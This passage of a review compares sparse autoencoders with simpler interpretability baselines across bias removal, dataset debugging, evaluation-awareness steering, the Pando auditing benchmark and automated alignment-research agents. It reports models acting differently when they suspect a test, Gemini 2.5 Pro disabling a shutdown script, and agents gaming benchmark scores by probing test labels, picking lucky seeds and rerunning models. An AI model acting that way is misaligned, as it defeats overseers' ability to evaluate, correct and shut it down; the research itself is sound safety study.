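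But UNMASK could not remove the correlation from the ambiguous set by itself. It screens patterns by looking at texts where the pattern is present and the label disagrees, and the set contains no male nurses. One of its optional filters also discards patterns that cover nearly every example of a label, on the assumption that they define the label. When the correlation is perfect, that filter would discard "contains the word 'she'" as part of the definition of a nurse. A person could still read the list of candidates, notice the pronouns and delete them.

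### A cue that no word list would catch

Word deletion works when the cue consists of particular words. Suppose a classifier has to tell software reviews from electronics reviews, but in the training data all the software reviews are positive and all the electronics reviews are negative. It might learn to detect whether the reviewer was satisfied instead of which kind of product was reviewed. Deleting words like "great" and "terrible" would weaken this cue but not remove it, because complaints such as "I sent it back after two days" contain no obvious sentiment words.

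SHIFT might do better here if the SAE has latents for negative opinions in general. If it only has latents for words like "terrible," SHIFT will have the same problem as the word list. A fair comparison would also need a stronger baseline than a word list, since a language model could rewrite every review in a neutral tone.

The critic wanted tests on concepts that matter more for safety. For example, a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) might favor flattering answers over correct ones. No particular words separate a correct answer from one that only looks correct to the person rating it, and rewriting the text wouldn't obviously help.

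### The automated score in SAEBench

Reading latents by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT in their 2024 paper. In one version, a language model takes the place of the human judge. In another, the researchers train a second probe to predict gender and delete the latents that contribute most to it. They measure a latent's contribution as

(d · w) × (average value for women − average value for men)

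where d is the latent's dictionary direction and w is the gender probe's list of weights. A latent ranks high if its direction matters to the gender probe and it is also more active for one gender than the other. SAEs got similar scores with and without the language model's judgment, with a correlation of 0.81.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adopted the version with the gender probe as one of the suite's eight metrics, under the name spurious correlation removal. The score is the accuracy gained by deletion divided by the gain that was possible:

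score = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy)

For the original SHIFT result without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1, or about 0.86. A score of 0 means deletion brought no improvement, and 1 means it matched the oracle. Scores can exceed 1, as the critic's 93.7% would with the same two reference values, scoring 1.02.

Automating SHIFT removed what was distinctive about it, because the benchmark uses gender labels to choose the latents and nobody has to read the latents. The benchmark measures whether an SAE keeps gender in a small number of latents that are separate from the ones for profession. By Marks's definition, this is no longer a test of interpretability.

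SAEBench applied the score to seven SAE designs, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. The main results come from deleting 20 latents. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow latents together, scored best, even though it reconstructs activations slightly worse than some other designs. Most designs scored lower as their dictionaries grew. The researchers suspect that a large dictionary splits a concept like gender into many narrow latents, so deleting a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. Later work on SAE design, such as *AbsTopK* (2025), also uses the score.

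The score therefore mainly ranks SAEs against each other. SAEBench's charts include one method that isn't an SAE, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and treats them as latents. But the benchmark doesn't run word deletion, the concept bottleneck or any of the standard methods for erasing a concept from activations. The 2024 paper explains that its goal was to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on those methods. A high score is evidence that one SAE isolates gender better than another, but it doesn't measure whether an SAE is a good way to fix a biased classifier.

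The 2024 paper also reports a result that makes the task look less natural. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained with large batches had almost no gender bias to remove. Its gender accuracy was below 55%, barely above chance, although gender predicted the training labels perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues switched to small batches so that the probe would learn both profession and gender. It still relied mostly on profession, so they reversed the task and deleted profession latents to get a better gender classifier. For nurses and professors, this raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%.

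This is a reasonable way to measure how well an SAE separates two concepts. But a developer who only wanted an unbiased classifier might have gotten one by using the larger model and larger batches.

### Circuit-learning results from June 2026

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests CircuitLasso, a faster way of finding the relevant latents, on Bias in Bios. CircuitLasso replaces SHIFT's gradient estimates with a sparse linear regression that predicts the profession from the SAE latents at one layer. A person then examines the latents with the largest weights and deletes the ones related to gender, as in SHIFT. The table gives profession accuracy, with worst-group accuracy in parentheses.

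| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 61.9% (24.4%) | 69.6% (4.1%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% (67.7%) | 90.1% (86.8%) | 94.7% (91.5%) |
| SHIFT | 88.5% (76.0%) | 72.8% (43.7%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% (89.0%) | 94.2% (92.4%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% (75.8%) | 77.5% (50.5%) | 81.5% (69.8%) |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% (88.7%) | 95.1% (92.9%) | 96.9% (91.5%) |
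| Oracle | 93.0% (91.4%) | 95.1% (91.7%) | 95.7% (90.5%) |

CircuitLasso took between a seventh and an eighth of SHIFT's computing time on the two smaller models and less than an eighth on Gemma-2-9B. These figures exclude the time a person spends reading latents. Yin and colleagues present the speed as their contribution and the small gain in accuracy as a side benefit.

On the Gemma models, most of the improvement came from retraining. Deleting latents alone did little, because it raised accuracy on one half of the balanced set and lowered it on the other. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT without retraining raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about 43% to 74%, but lowered it on male professors and female nurses from 99% to 80%. The deleted latents evidently carried information about profession as well as gender.

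The concept bottleneck improved a lot with model size. On Pythia-70M it was 11 percentage points behind the best SAE method, but on Gemma-2-9B it was only 2 points behind and tied for the best worst-group accuracy. It uses a list of task-related words, while the SAE methods need a trained SAE for the model and a person to read dozens of latents. A developer using the larger model would have little reason to prefer the SAE.

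Yin and colleagues did not include word deletion, so their results don't show whether any of these methods beats it on the Gemma models.

### Tests with harder correlations

In the full Bias in Bios dataset, which covers 28 professions, gender is correlated with profession, but not perfectly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tested three methods that use gender labels to remove gender from a model's activations. It measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of men and of women in the same profession. With a retrained classifier, each method reduced this gap from 14.2 to about 13 points, with no significant difference between methods, and overall accuracy barely changed. Removing gender from the activations helped far less here than on the task with two professions and a perfect correlation.

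*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026) makes the test harder by fully reversing the correlation between gender and profession in the test data, so a classifier that relies on gender does worse than guessing. A quarter of the labels are also wrong. The paper pairs a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and builds two training sets. Gender fits the stereotype for 99% of the people in one set and 80% in the other.

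That study examines invariant risk minimization, a training method that favors cues whose relationship to the label is the same in every training set. Gender does not qualify because it predicts the label more reliably in one set than in the other. The method needs no SAE or word list, but it requires training sets that differ in the strength of the correlation, and SHIFT's ambiguous set does not provide these.

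Marks suggested the Amazon reviews as a better place to compare SHIFT with word deletion. There the classifier has to identify the product category, such as software or electronics, and the reviewer's opinion is the spurious cue. The 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues had already run the automated version of SHIFT on these reviews with Gemma-2-2B, and the score distinguished between SAEs much as it had on the biographies. Pythia-70M was too weak to identify the product categories. Neither that paper nor SAEBench ran word deletion on the reviews.

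## Case reports and planted-answer tests of explaining data and models

In nearly all the comparisons so far, someone had already named the concept to steer toward, detect or remove. Even critics of SAEs tend to recommend them for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. He said they lose to linear probes and simple steering directions when the researcher already roughly knows the concept.

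In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction to defend SAEs. In steering and detection, the concept is an input to the task, while in discovery it is the output. They argue that an SAE's errors matter less in discovery, because a researcher can check a hypothesis without the SAE. For example, if a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label headlines for protests directly and test the idea without the latent. A latent that misses half of the protest headlines would be a poor detector but could still lead to the right hypothesis.

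Peng and colleagues point to an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many readers engage with a headline. Its SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, fitting a topic model or counting phrases. Peng and colleagues accept that someone could agree with all this and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

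### Faults in three datasets

While building their harmful-intent dataset, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of them seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions.

The researchers were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts. They thought another method would plausibly have worked given more time, but did not try one on this dataset. A simple count of the words and punctuation marks in each class would almost certainly have put the question mark near the top. The SAE helped because they were already looking at latents for another reason.

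Kantamneni and colleagues found a different fault in CoLA, one of their 113 datasets and a standard collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, with an AUROC of 0.76. When it was active on a sentence labeled grammatical, the sentence was often ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. That figure may be too high, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

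They later found that an ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same faulty labels, also picked out mislabeled sentences. On the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, the latent agreed with the vote more often than the regression did, but this test favors any classifier that fits the original labels poorly. The original labels score zero on those sentences by definition, and a coin flip would score 50%. Over all the sentences, the latent and the regression were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones.

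Another of their datasets mixes texts by people with texts by ChatGPT. A latent that responds mainly to periods and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. The probes in this study read only the last token, so they could do well without learning anything about how people and ChatGPT write. When the researchers ran their logistic regression baseline on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it scored highest on punctuation. The baseline therefore revealed the same fault, as would a count of the last characters.

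For both datasets, the researchers tried the baseline after they knew what they were looking for. They showed that an ordinary probe contained the information, but not that anyone would have thought to check for it. They had already been training logistic regressions on these datasets without noticing either fault.

They also see two lasting advantages for SAEs. Descriptions of the latents are already available on websites such as Neuronpedia, while researchers have to run a new probe over a large body of text before they can interpret it. Latents can also show separately several cues that a probe would combine into one direction.

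### Hidden correlations in a collection of texts

These reports describe successes, but none of them set out to compare tools. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) set up such a comparison in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by hiding correlations in a collection of texts. Their co-authors included Smith and Nanda, whose team had by then moved away from sparse autoencoder research.

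In one test, researchers added ten generated texts to 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and some gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The researchers then ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B and used an SAE to record which of about 61,500 labeled latents were active. The model only reads the texts, so the method can be used on text from any source.

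For each pair of latents, the researchers computed how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict:

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁ × p₂)) / (−log p₁₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts in which each latent is active, and p₁₂ is the share in which both are. The NPMI is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. Suppose 4 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all 4 Croatian texts contain emojis. The NPMI is then 3.91 / 5.52, or about 0.71. The researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet."

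This method recovered the planted correlations. As a baseline, the researchers gave the texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations. The model's answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, and it found the planted correlations in only some of the ten shuffles.

This is better evidence for SAEs than the case reports, because both methods had the same chance to find a known answer. But a single request to a language model is a fairly weak baseline. In a stronger one, a language model would tag each text separately and a program would count how often each pair of tags appears together, although this would cost more.

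Jiang and colleagues also searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model. Latents for math, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to math problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct." The language-model baseline did not find this pattern.

The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase "I hope it is correct". It used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even in coding problems. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model family Tulu-3 comes from, never used it. Counting repeated phrases in the responses would probably also have found the phrase, but would not have shown which features of a prompt trigger it.

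### Steering a model that suspects a test

The best-known case involving a model's behavior concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did, but it wrote in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behavior might not carry over to real use.

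To find out, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content." The other four came from pairs of prompts. One was the activation after "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation after "The following is a real scenario."

Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less. Some directions also raised the misbehavior rate, to 8–9% at most, while most left it between 0 and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen latents, though this did not match the strength used for the prompt-pair directions. The control reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehavior, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model,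 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. In another set of scenarios, about financial crime, steering caused no misbehavior.

Nanda credits the success to subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts, and contrasts this with years of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's account only partly supports him. In longer simulated conversations, two directions increased several kinds of misbehavior. One came from the fictional and real prompts, but the other was the latent for "fake or suspicious content." The researchers had found that latent by checking which latents became more active on misalignment tests during training. Still, nobody needed an SAE to discover that the model suspected a test, because they could read this in its responses.

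Black-box methods could have answered part of the question. The most direct would be to rewrite the scenarios until the model stops calling them tests, and Anthropic concludes that more realistic tests are needed. Researchers could also tell the model that it isn't being tested, or delete its remarks about tests from its reasoning and let it continue. The experiment's only baselines were steering with random latents and no steering, so it doesn't show how well these alternatives would have worked.

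Anthropic did use one method that needs only output scores. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an older one by choosing each token according to

new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α at 1, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary model had not.

It is harder for a black-box method to show that a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test. When the researchers steered the model away from a "testing" direction, it deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken suspicion contributed to the refusal, but steering may instead have weakened the model's reasoning, or the direction may have included something related to ethics.

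In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

### A model trained to mark suspected tests

What a model writes can be a poor guide to what it has recognized. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

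To study how models behave when they suspect a test but don't say so, the researchers needed a model whose suspicions they could check. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The researchers then used the sign to label each answer by whether the model suspected a test.

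They tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using three kinds of white-box method. These were linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (which translates an activation into words), and activation oracles (copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation). They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant.

The median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.66 for the best version of probes, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the best version of activation oracles. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the best versions were picked from many by their scores on the same benchmarks. On one benchmark, the prompt's first word predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a method could do well there without detecting any suspicion.

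The detection test compared white-box methods only with each other. The nearest thing to a behavioral measure is the original Qwen model's responses to the same prompts. Its remarks about test questions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the sign, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. This can't be compared directly with an AUROC, so we don't know whether a black-box detector would have done better.

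Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts with activation steering as ways to change the model's belief. The table shows how often the sign appeared on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Change | Answers with the sign |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Prompt says the model is deployed | 98.3% |
| Steering toward "deployed" | 90.6% |
| Prompt says this is not an evaluation | 0.1% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt was far more effective than steering when the sentence was well chosen, but less effective when it was not. A similar sentence might have worked on Sonnet 4.5, although a model that already classifies the situation as a likely test could treat the sentence as further evidence. The Qwen model may also have been unusually sensitive to such statements, because its training tied the sign to whether it was being evaluated.

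The sign is also an imperfect label for suspicion. It appears mostly after exam-like questions, and it seldom appeared on tool-use tasks, even when the prompt described the task as an evaluation. So some of the detectors' errors may come from the difference between the sign and suspicion in general.

### Recovering a hidden decision rule

*Pando* (2026) is a benchmark in which the planted answer is the rule behind a model's decisions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to give yes-or-no answers about cars, films or possible policy violations. Ten named fields, such as price or color, describe each case. Every copy follows its own hidden decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. For example, one tree leads to "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

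The researchers worried that an audit can credit a white-box tool with something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. So they trained a third of the copies to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third to give no reasons, and a third to confidently give false reasons involving fields entirely different from those in the real rule.

The auditor, GPT-5.1, receives ten of a copy's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then proposes a rule to explain how the copy decides. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases, and the score is the share of cases where its answer matches the copy's decision.

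The researchers also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve the best achievable accuracy:

gain ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information the tool's output provides about the copy's decision on a new case, beyond that in the ten examples, the copy's stated reasons and the case itself. If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

| What the auditor gets besides the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
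|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| (Vote among decision trees, no auditor) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The gradient method measures how much the copy's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" would change if the tokens describing a field changed slightly. RelP is a modified version of this calculation. Circuit tracing is meant to map how latents influence one another between the input and the answer.

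When the copies gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAE latents and circuit tracing did not reliably help. The advantage was larger when the auditor had less information. With three examples instead of ten, RelP added about 10 points.

The last row of the table reports a baseline that uses no internals and no language model. It draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest on each new case. It scored about as well as plain gradients, and almost as well as RelP when the copies gave false reasons. The comparison is not quite fair, because this baseline assumes that the rule is a decision tree. Still, the result shows that the auditor could have gained much of the extra accuracy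 by using the ten examples better.

Gradients have a clearer advantage in identifying which fields matter. For copies that gave no reasons, RelP had an F1 score of 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the vote, 63.2% for SAE latents and 61.6% for the auditor with no tool.

### Why gradients helped and SAE latents did not

Gradients measure what affects the decision, while the SAE readouts mostly showed what the input contained. One copy's rule was to say yes to used cars. Given a used BMW, RelP scored "condition" highest, followed closely by price. Some SAE latents concerned the condition of items, but latents for BMWs and car models scored higher. A BMW latent is active whenever the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision, so the auditor couldn't tell which latents mattered.

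Zhong and colleagues tested this on the copies that judged cars. After accounting for which field a score belonged to and the field's value, they measured how much of the remaining variation depended on whether the field was in the rule. This explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in plain gradients' scores, but about 2% or less in the SAE methods' scores.

One possible defense of the SAEs is that they came from the Gemma Scope collection, which predates the fine-tuning, so they may have had no latents for the new rules. Another is that fine-tuning may have moved the copies too far from the original model. The researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning to keep the copies closer to the original, but this didn't help.

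The other defense is that Pando does not really test discovery, because the auditor already has the names of the ten fields and only has to work out which ones matter. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for cases where nobody has such a list. Pando is therefore strong evidence against using these SAE readouts to explain a particular decision, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to come up with ideas.

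### An automated search for a better auditor

Pando produces a score that a research agent can try to improve. The researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on the auditing method for about 25.5 hours, which cost around $600. It tried 78 variants and scored each one on car-buying copies that gave no reasons. People kept the process running and offered general encouragement but no advice about methods.

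The agent started by combining stated reasons with gradients. It improved this by adding RelP, having a program propose candidate rules, checking those rules with structured prompts, and presenting the information more compactly. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones that used SAE latents, attention weights and hidden states.

The final method was 82.7% accurate on the car-buying copies, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. On the other scenarios and on copies that gave false reasons, it gained only about 1 point. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. Gains in identifying the right fields were a little larger, at 2 to 5 points.

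In this run, an agent working toward a task score gave up on SAEs but kept a simpler white-box method. The task may have encouraged this, since the auditor is scored on a rule it has to state in words. An agent that only had to predict the decisions could have skipped stating the rule.

### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Case reports can't show how often a tool fails. Kantamneni and colleagues described two faulty datasets that their latents exposed, but nobody knows how many faults the latents missed in the other 111. Researchers also have little reason to report the time they spent on suspicious latents that turned out to mean nothing.

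Planted answers let researchers count what a method misses, but the researchers also decide what the planted faults look like. Croatian texts full of emojis are probably easier to notice than most natural correlations, and few real models base their decisions on ten labeled fields. *Pando* treats its negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, since most white-box tools failed even in a simple setting. That is reasonable if natural faults are harder versions of the planted ones. But some natural faults may differ in kind, and an SAE could do better on those that involve concepts common in its training data.

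## What research teams and AI agents did when judged by task success

After judging its work by practical tasks, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back on sparse autoencoders but kept studying model internals. In two Anthropic studies, AI agents working toward benchmark scores also used activations in some of their methods, mostly to improve training. The scoring did not require the agents to explain what the activations meant.

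### How Google DeepMind's team changed direction

When Smith and colleagues published the harmful-intent experiment in March 2025, they also announced that they were giving lower priority to fundamental research on understanding and improving SAEs. They didn't think their own result was enough to justify this. But other groups had reported similar results for probing, steering and unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge), and the few clear wins for SAEs were mostly on niche or contrived tasks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines.

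The team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for debugging mysterious behavior. It planned to shift to comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a broader change. Complete reverse-engineering, a full account of how a network computes its outputs, was no longer its main goal.

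| Dropped or given lower priority | Kept |
|---|---|
| Complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal | Partial explanations of particular behaviors |
| Research on better SAEs | SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for |
| Reconstruction error as a measure of progress | Probes, steering and other uses of activations |
| Open-ended exploration with no check on its results | Exploration with a time limit, ideally two weeks, and a test at the end |

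The team called reverse-engineering networks "one bet among several" and did not ask others to stop doing it. It wanted researchers to judge this work by results on tasks, like any other approach.

A project under the new approach starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on a current model that should indicate progress toward the goal. For example, they might try to suppress one behavior a model shows only when it suspects it is being tested.

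The team also adopted a rule it calls "method minimalism." Researchers should first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They should move to complex methods, or invent new ones, only when the simple ones fail.

The team had worked this way when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. Following the simplest-method rule, they explained the model's behavior without using more resource-intensive white-box methods to study its internals.

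A proxy task can also reward understanding directly. In one of the team's examples, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. In another, the task is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. So the team's criterion is broader than an outcome reward that ignores how anyone got the result.

The team had other reasons for the change besides task results. It was disappointed with progress on reverse-engineering, wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and thought that newer models showed more behavior worth studying. Still, it wrote that it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence without testing them on tasks.

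In the 113-dataset comparison, early wins for SAEs also disappeared under closer checks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, says they "really wanted SAEs to win." Neither team seems to have started out looking for a reason to abandon SAEs. Some researchers object that the pragmatic approach neglects basic science.

### Agents that trained a strong model on a weak model's labels

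In 2026, Anthropic published two studies of agents that do alignment research by themselves. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The weak model's labels contain mistakes, and a good method gets the strong model to learn the task without copying those mistakes.

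The score is called performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test data. The student is the strong model trained with the method under test, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

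The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. Because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could change one test example's label and work out the correct answer from whether the score rose. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a separate coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak model's labels or the strong model's abilities.

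Because submissions were unlimited, the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat higher than the method would get on fresh data. But the best method also worked on math and coding tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. Another successful method gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. Each requires a way to identify which of the weak model's labels are reliable.

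| Method | PGR | Information used to judge the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | 0.93 | The strong model's activations |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The strong model's output probabilities |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | The strong model's activations |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The weak model's confidence |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | How much the training loss falls on each example |

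The best of these used a linear probe trained without labels. The strong model reads each pair of responses in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't change which response is better, so the probe is trained to find a direction in the activations whose answer flips with the order. The method then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak model agree, and very little to the others. It fine-tunes the strong model on the reweighted data, then adjusts it further to make its answers confident and consistent across the two orders.

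At least two of the agents' successful methods used activations. Neither required an agent or a person to understand what the activations represented, so both count as interpretability under the broad definition but not under Marks's. The researchers do not say which method reached 0.97, so it is unclear whether the winning method used the model's internals.

Some of the nine agents may have worked with model internals because the researchers had given each one a different research direction to start from. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents quickly settled on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions. They neglected others that would have helped them and reached a lower final score.

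Wen and colleagues say they can still understand the agents' ideas, and in far less time than it takes to invent them. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if researchers optimize only for outcomes, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

### Agents that fixed ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems, ten alignment failures that included deception, obeying jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

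The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them.

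For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Scoring agents on several benchmarks seems to have been important. When the researchers used a single benchmark for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%.

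Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it.

The comparison favors the agents because the researchers submitted written proposals that they couldn't test and revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores and so is probably somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. In another experiment, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

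The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of these, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, and 28% mainly used preference optimization, which trains the model to favor one response over another. The agents added activation steering to the main technique in 24% of the methods.

The use of steering varied a lot between failures. On sycophancy, 74% of the methods used it, including the winner. These methods typically steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the original to imitate the copy, so the finished model had the behavior in its weights and needed no steering.

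To find out which ingredients mattered, the researchers repeated the sycophancy search with some of them forbidden.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to imitate a version of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain in the last row to steering. Each row comes from a single search on one small model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If Chen and colleagues are right, the agents used activations here because doing so raised the score, and task rewards do not always push agents toward methods that ignore internals.

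In two other cases, agents used findings from earlier interpretability research. On jailbreaks, many methods combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction," a direction in a model's activations that affects whether it refuses a request, which interpretability researchers had described in 2024. On deception, the best method trained only the model's attention layers. The agent chose this because earlier work had found that models retrieve facts mainly in other layers, so leaving those unchanged should protect what the model knows. The researchers did not test whether this choice helped.

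The agents may not have found these techniques on their own. Before each search, other agents surveyed the literature and were told to include activation steering among their topics. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on the same failure tended to settle on whatever method dominated the published research. Agents like these might keep using interpretability findings as long as people publish them, but we can infer little from this about whether they would produce such findings themselves.

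Besides being scored, an agent had to write a short paper before training to describe its method and the reasons for it. A monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. This requirement helps people follow what the agent did, but the agent doesn't have to find out what changed inside the model.

The monitoring also caught attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a winner.

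In a final experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Their best result scored 65% in a behavioral audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The rules allowed these agents only to create training data, so the result can't show whether they would have chosen to use internals.

None of the methods that either Anthropic study describes in detail uses an SAE. Similarly, the agent in the automated search on *Pando* discarded SAE latents but kept gradients.

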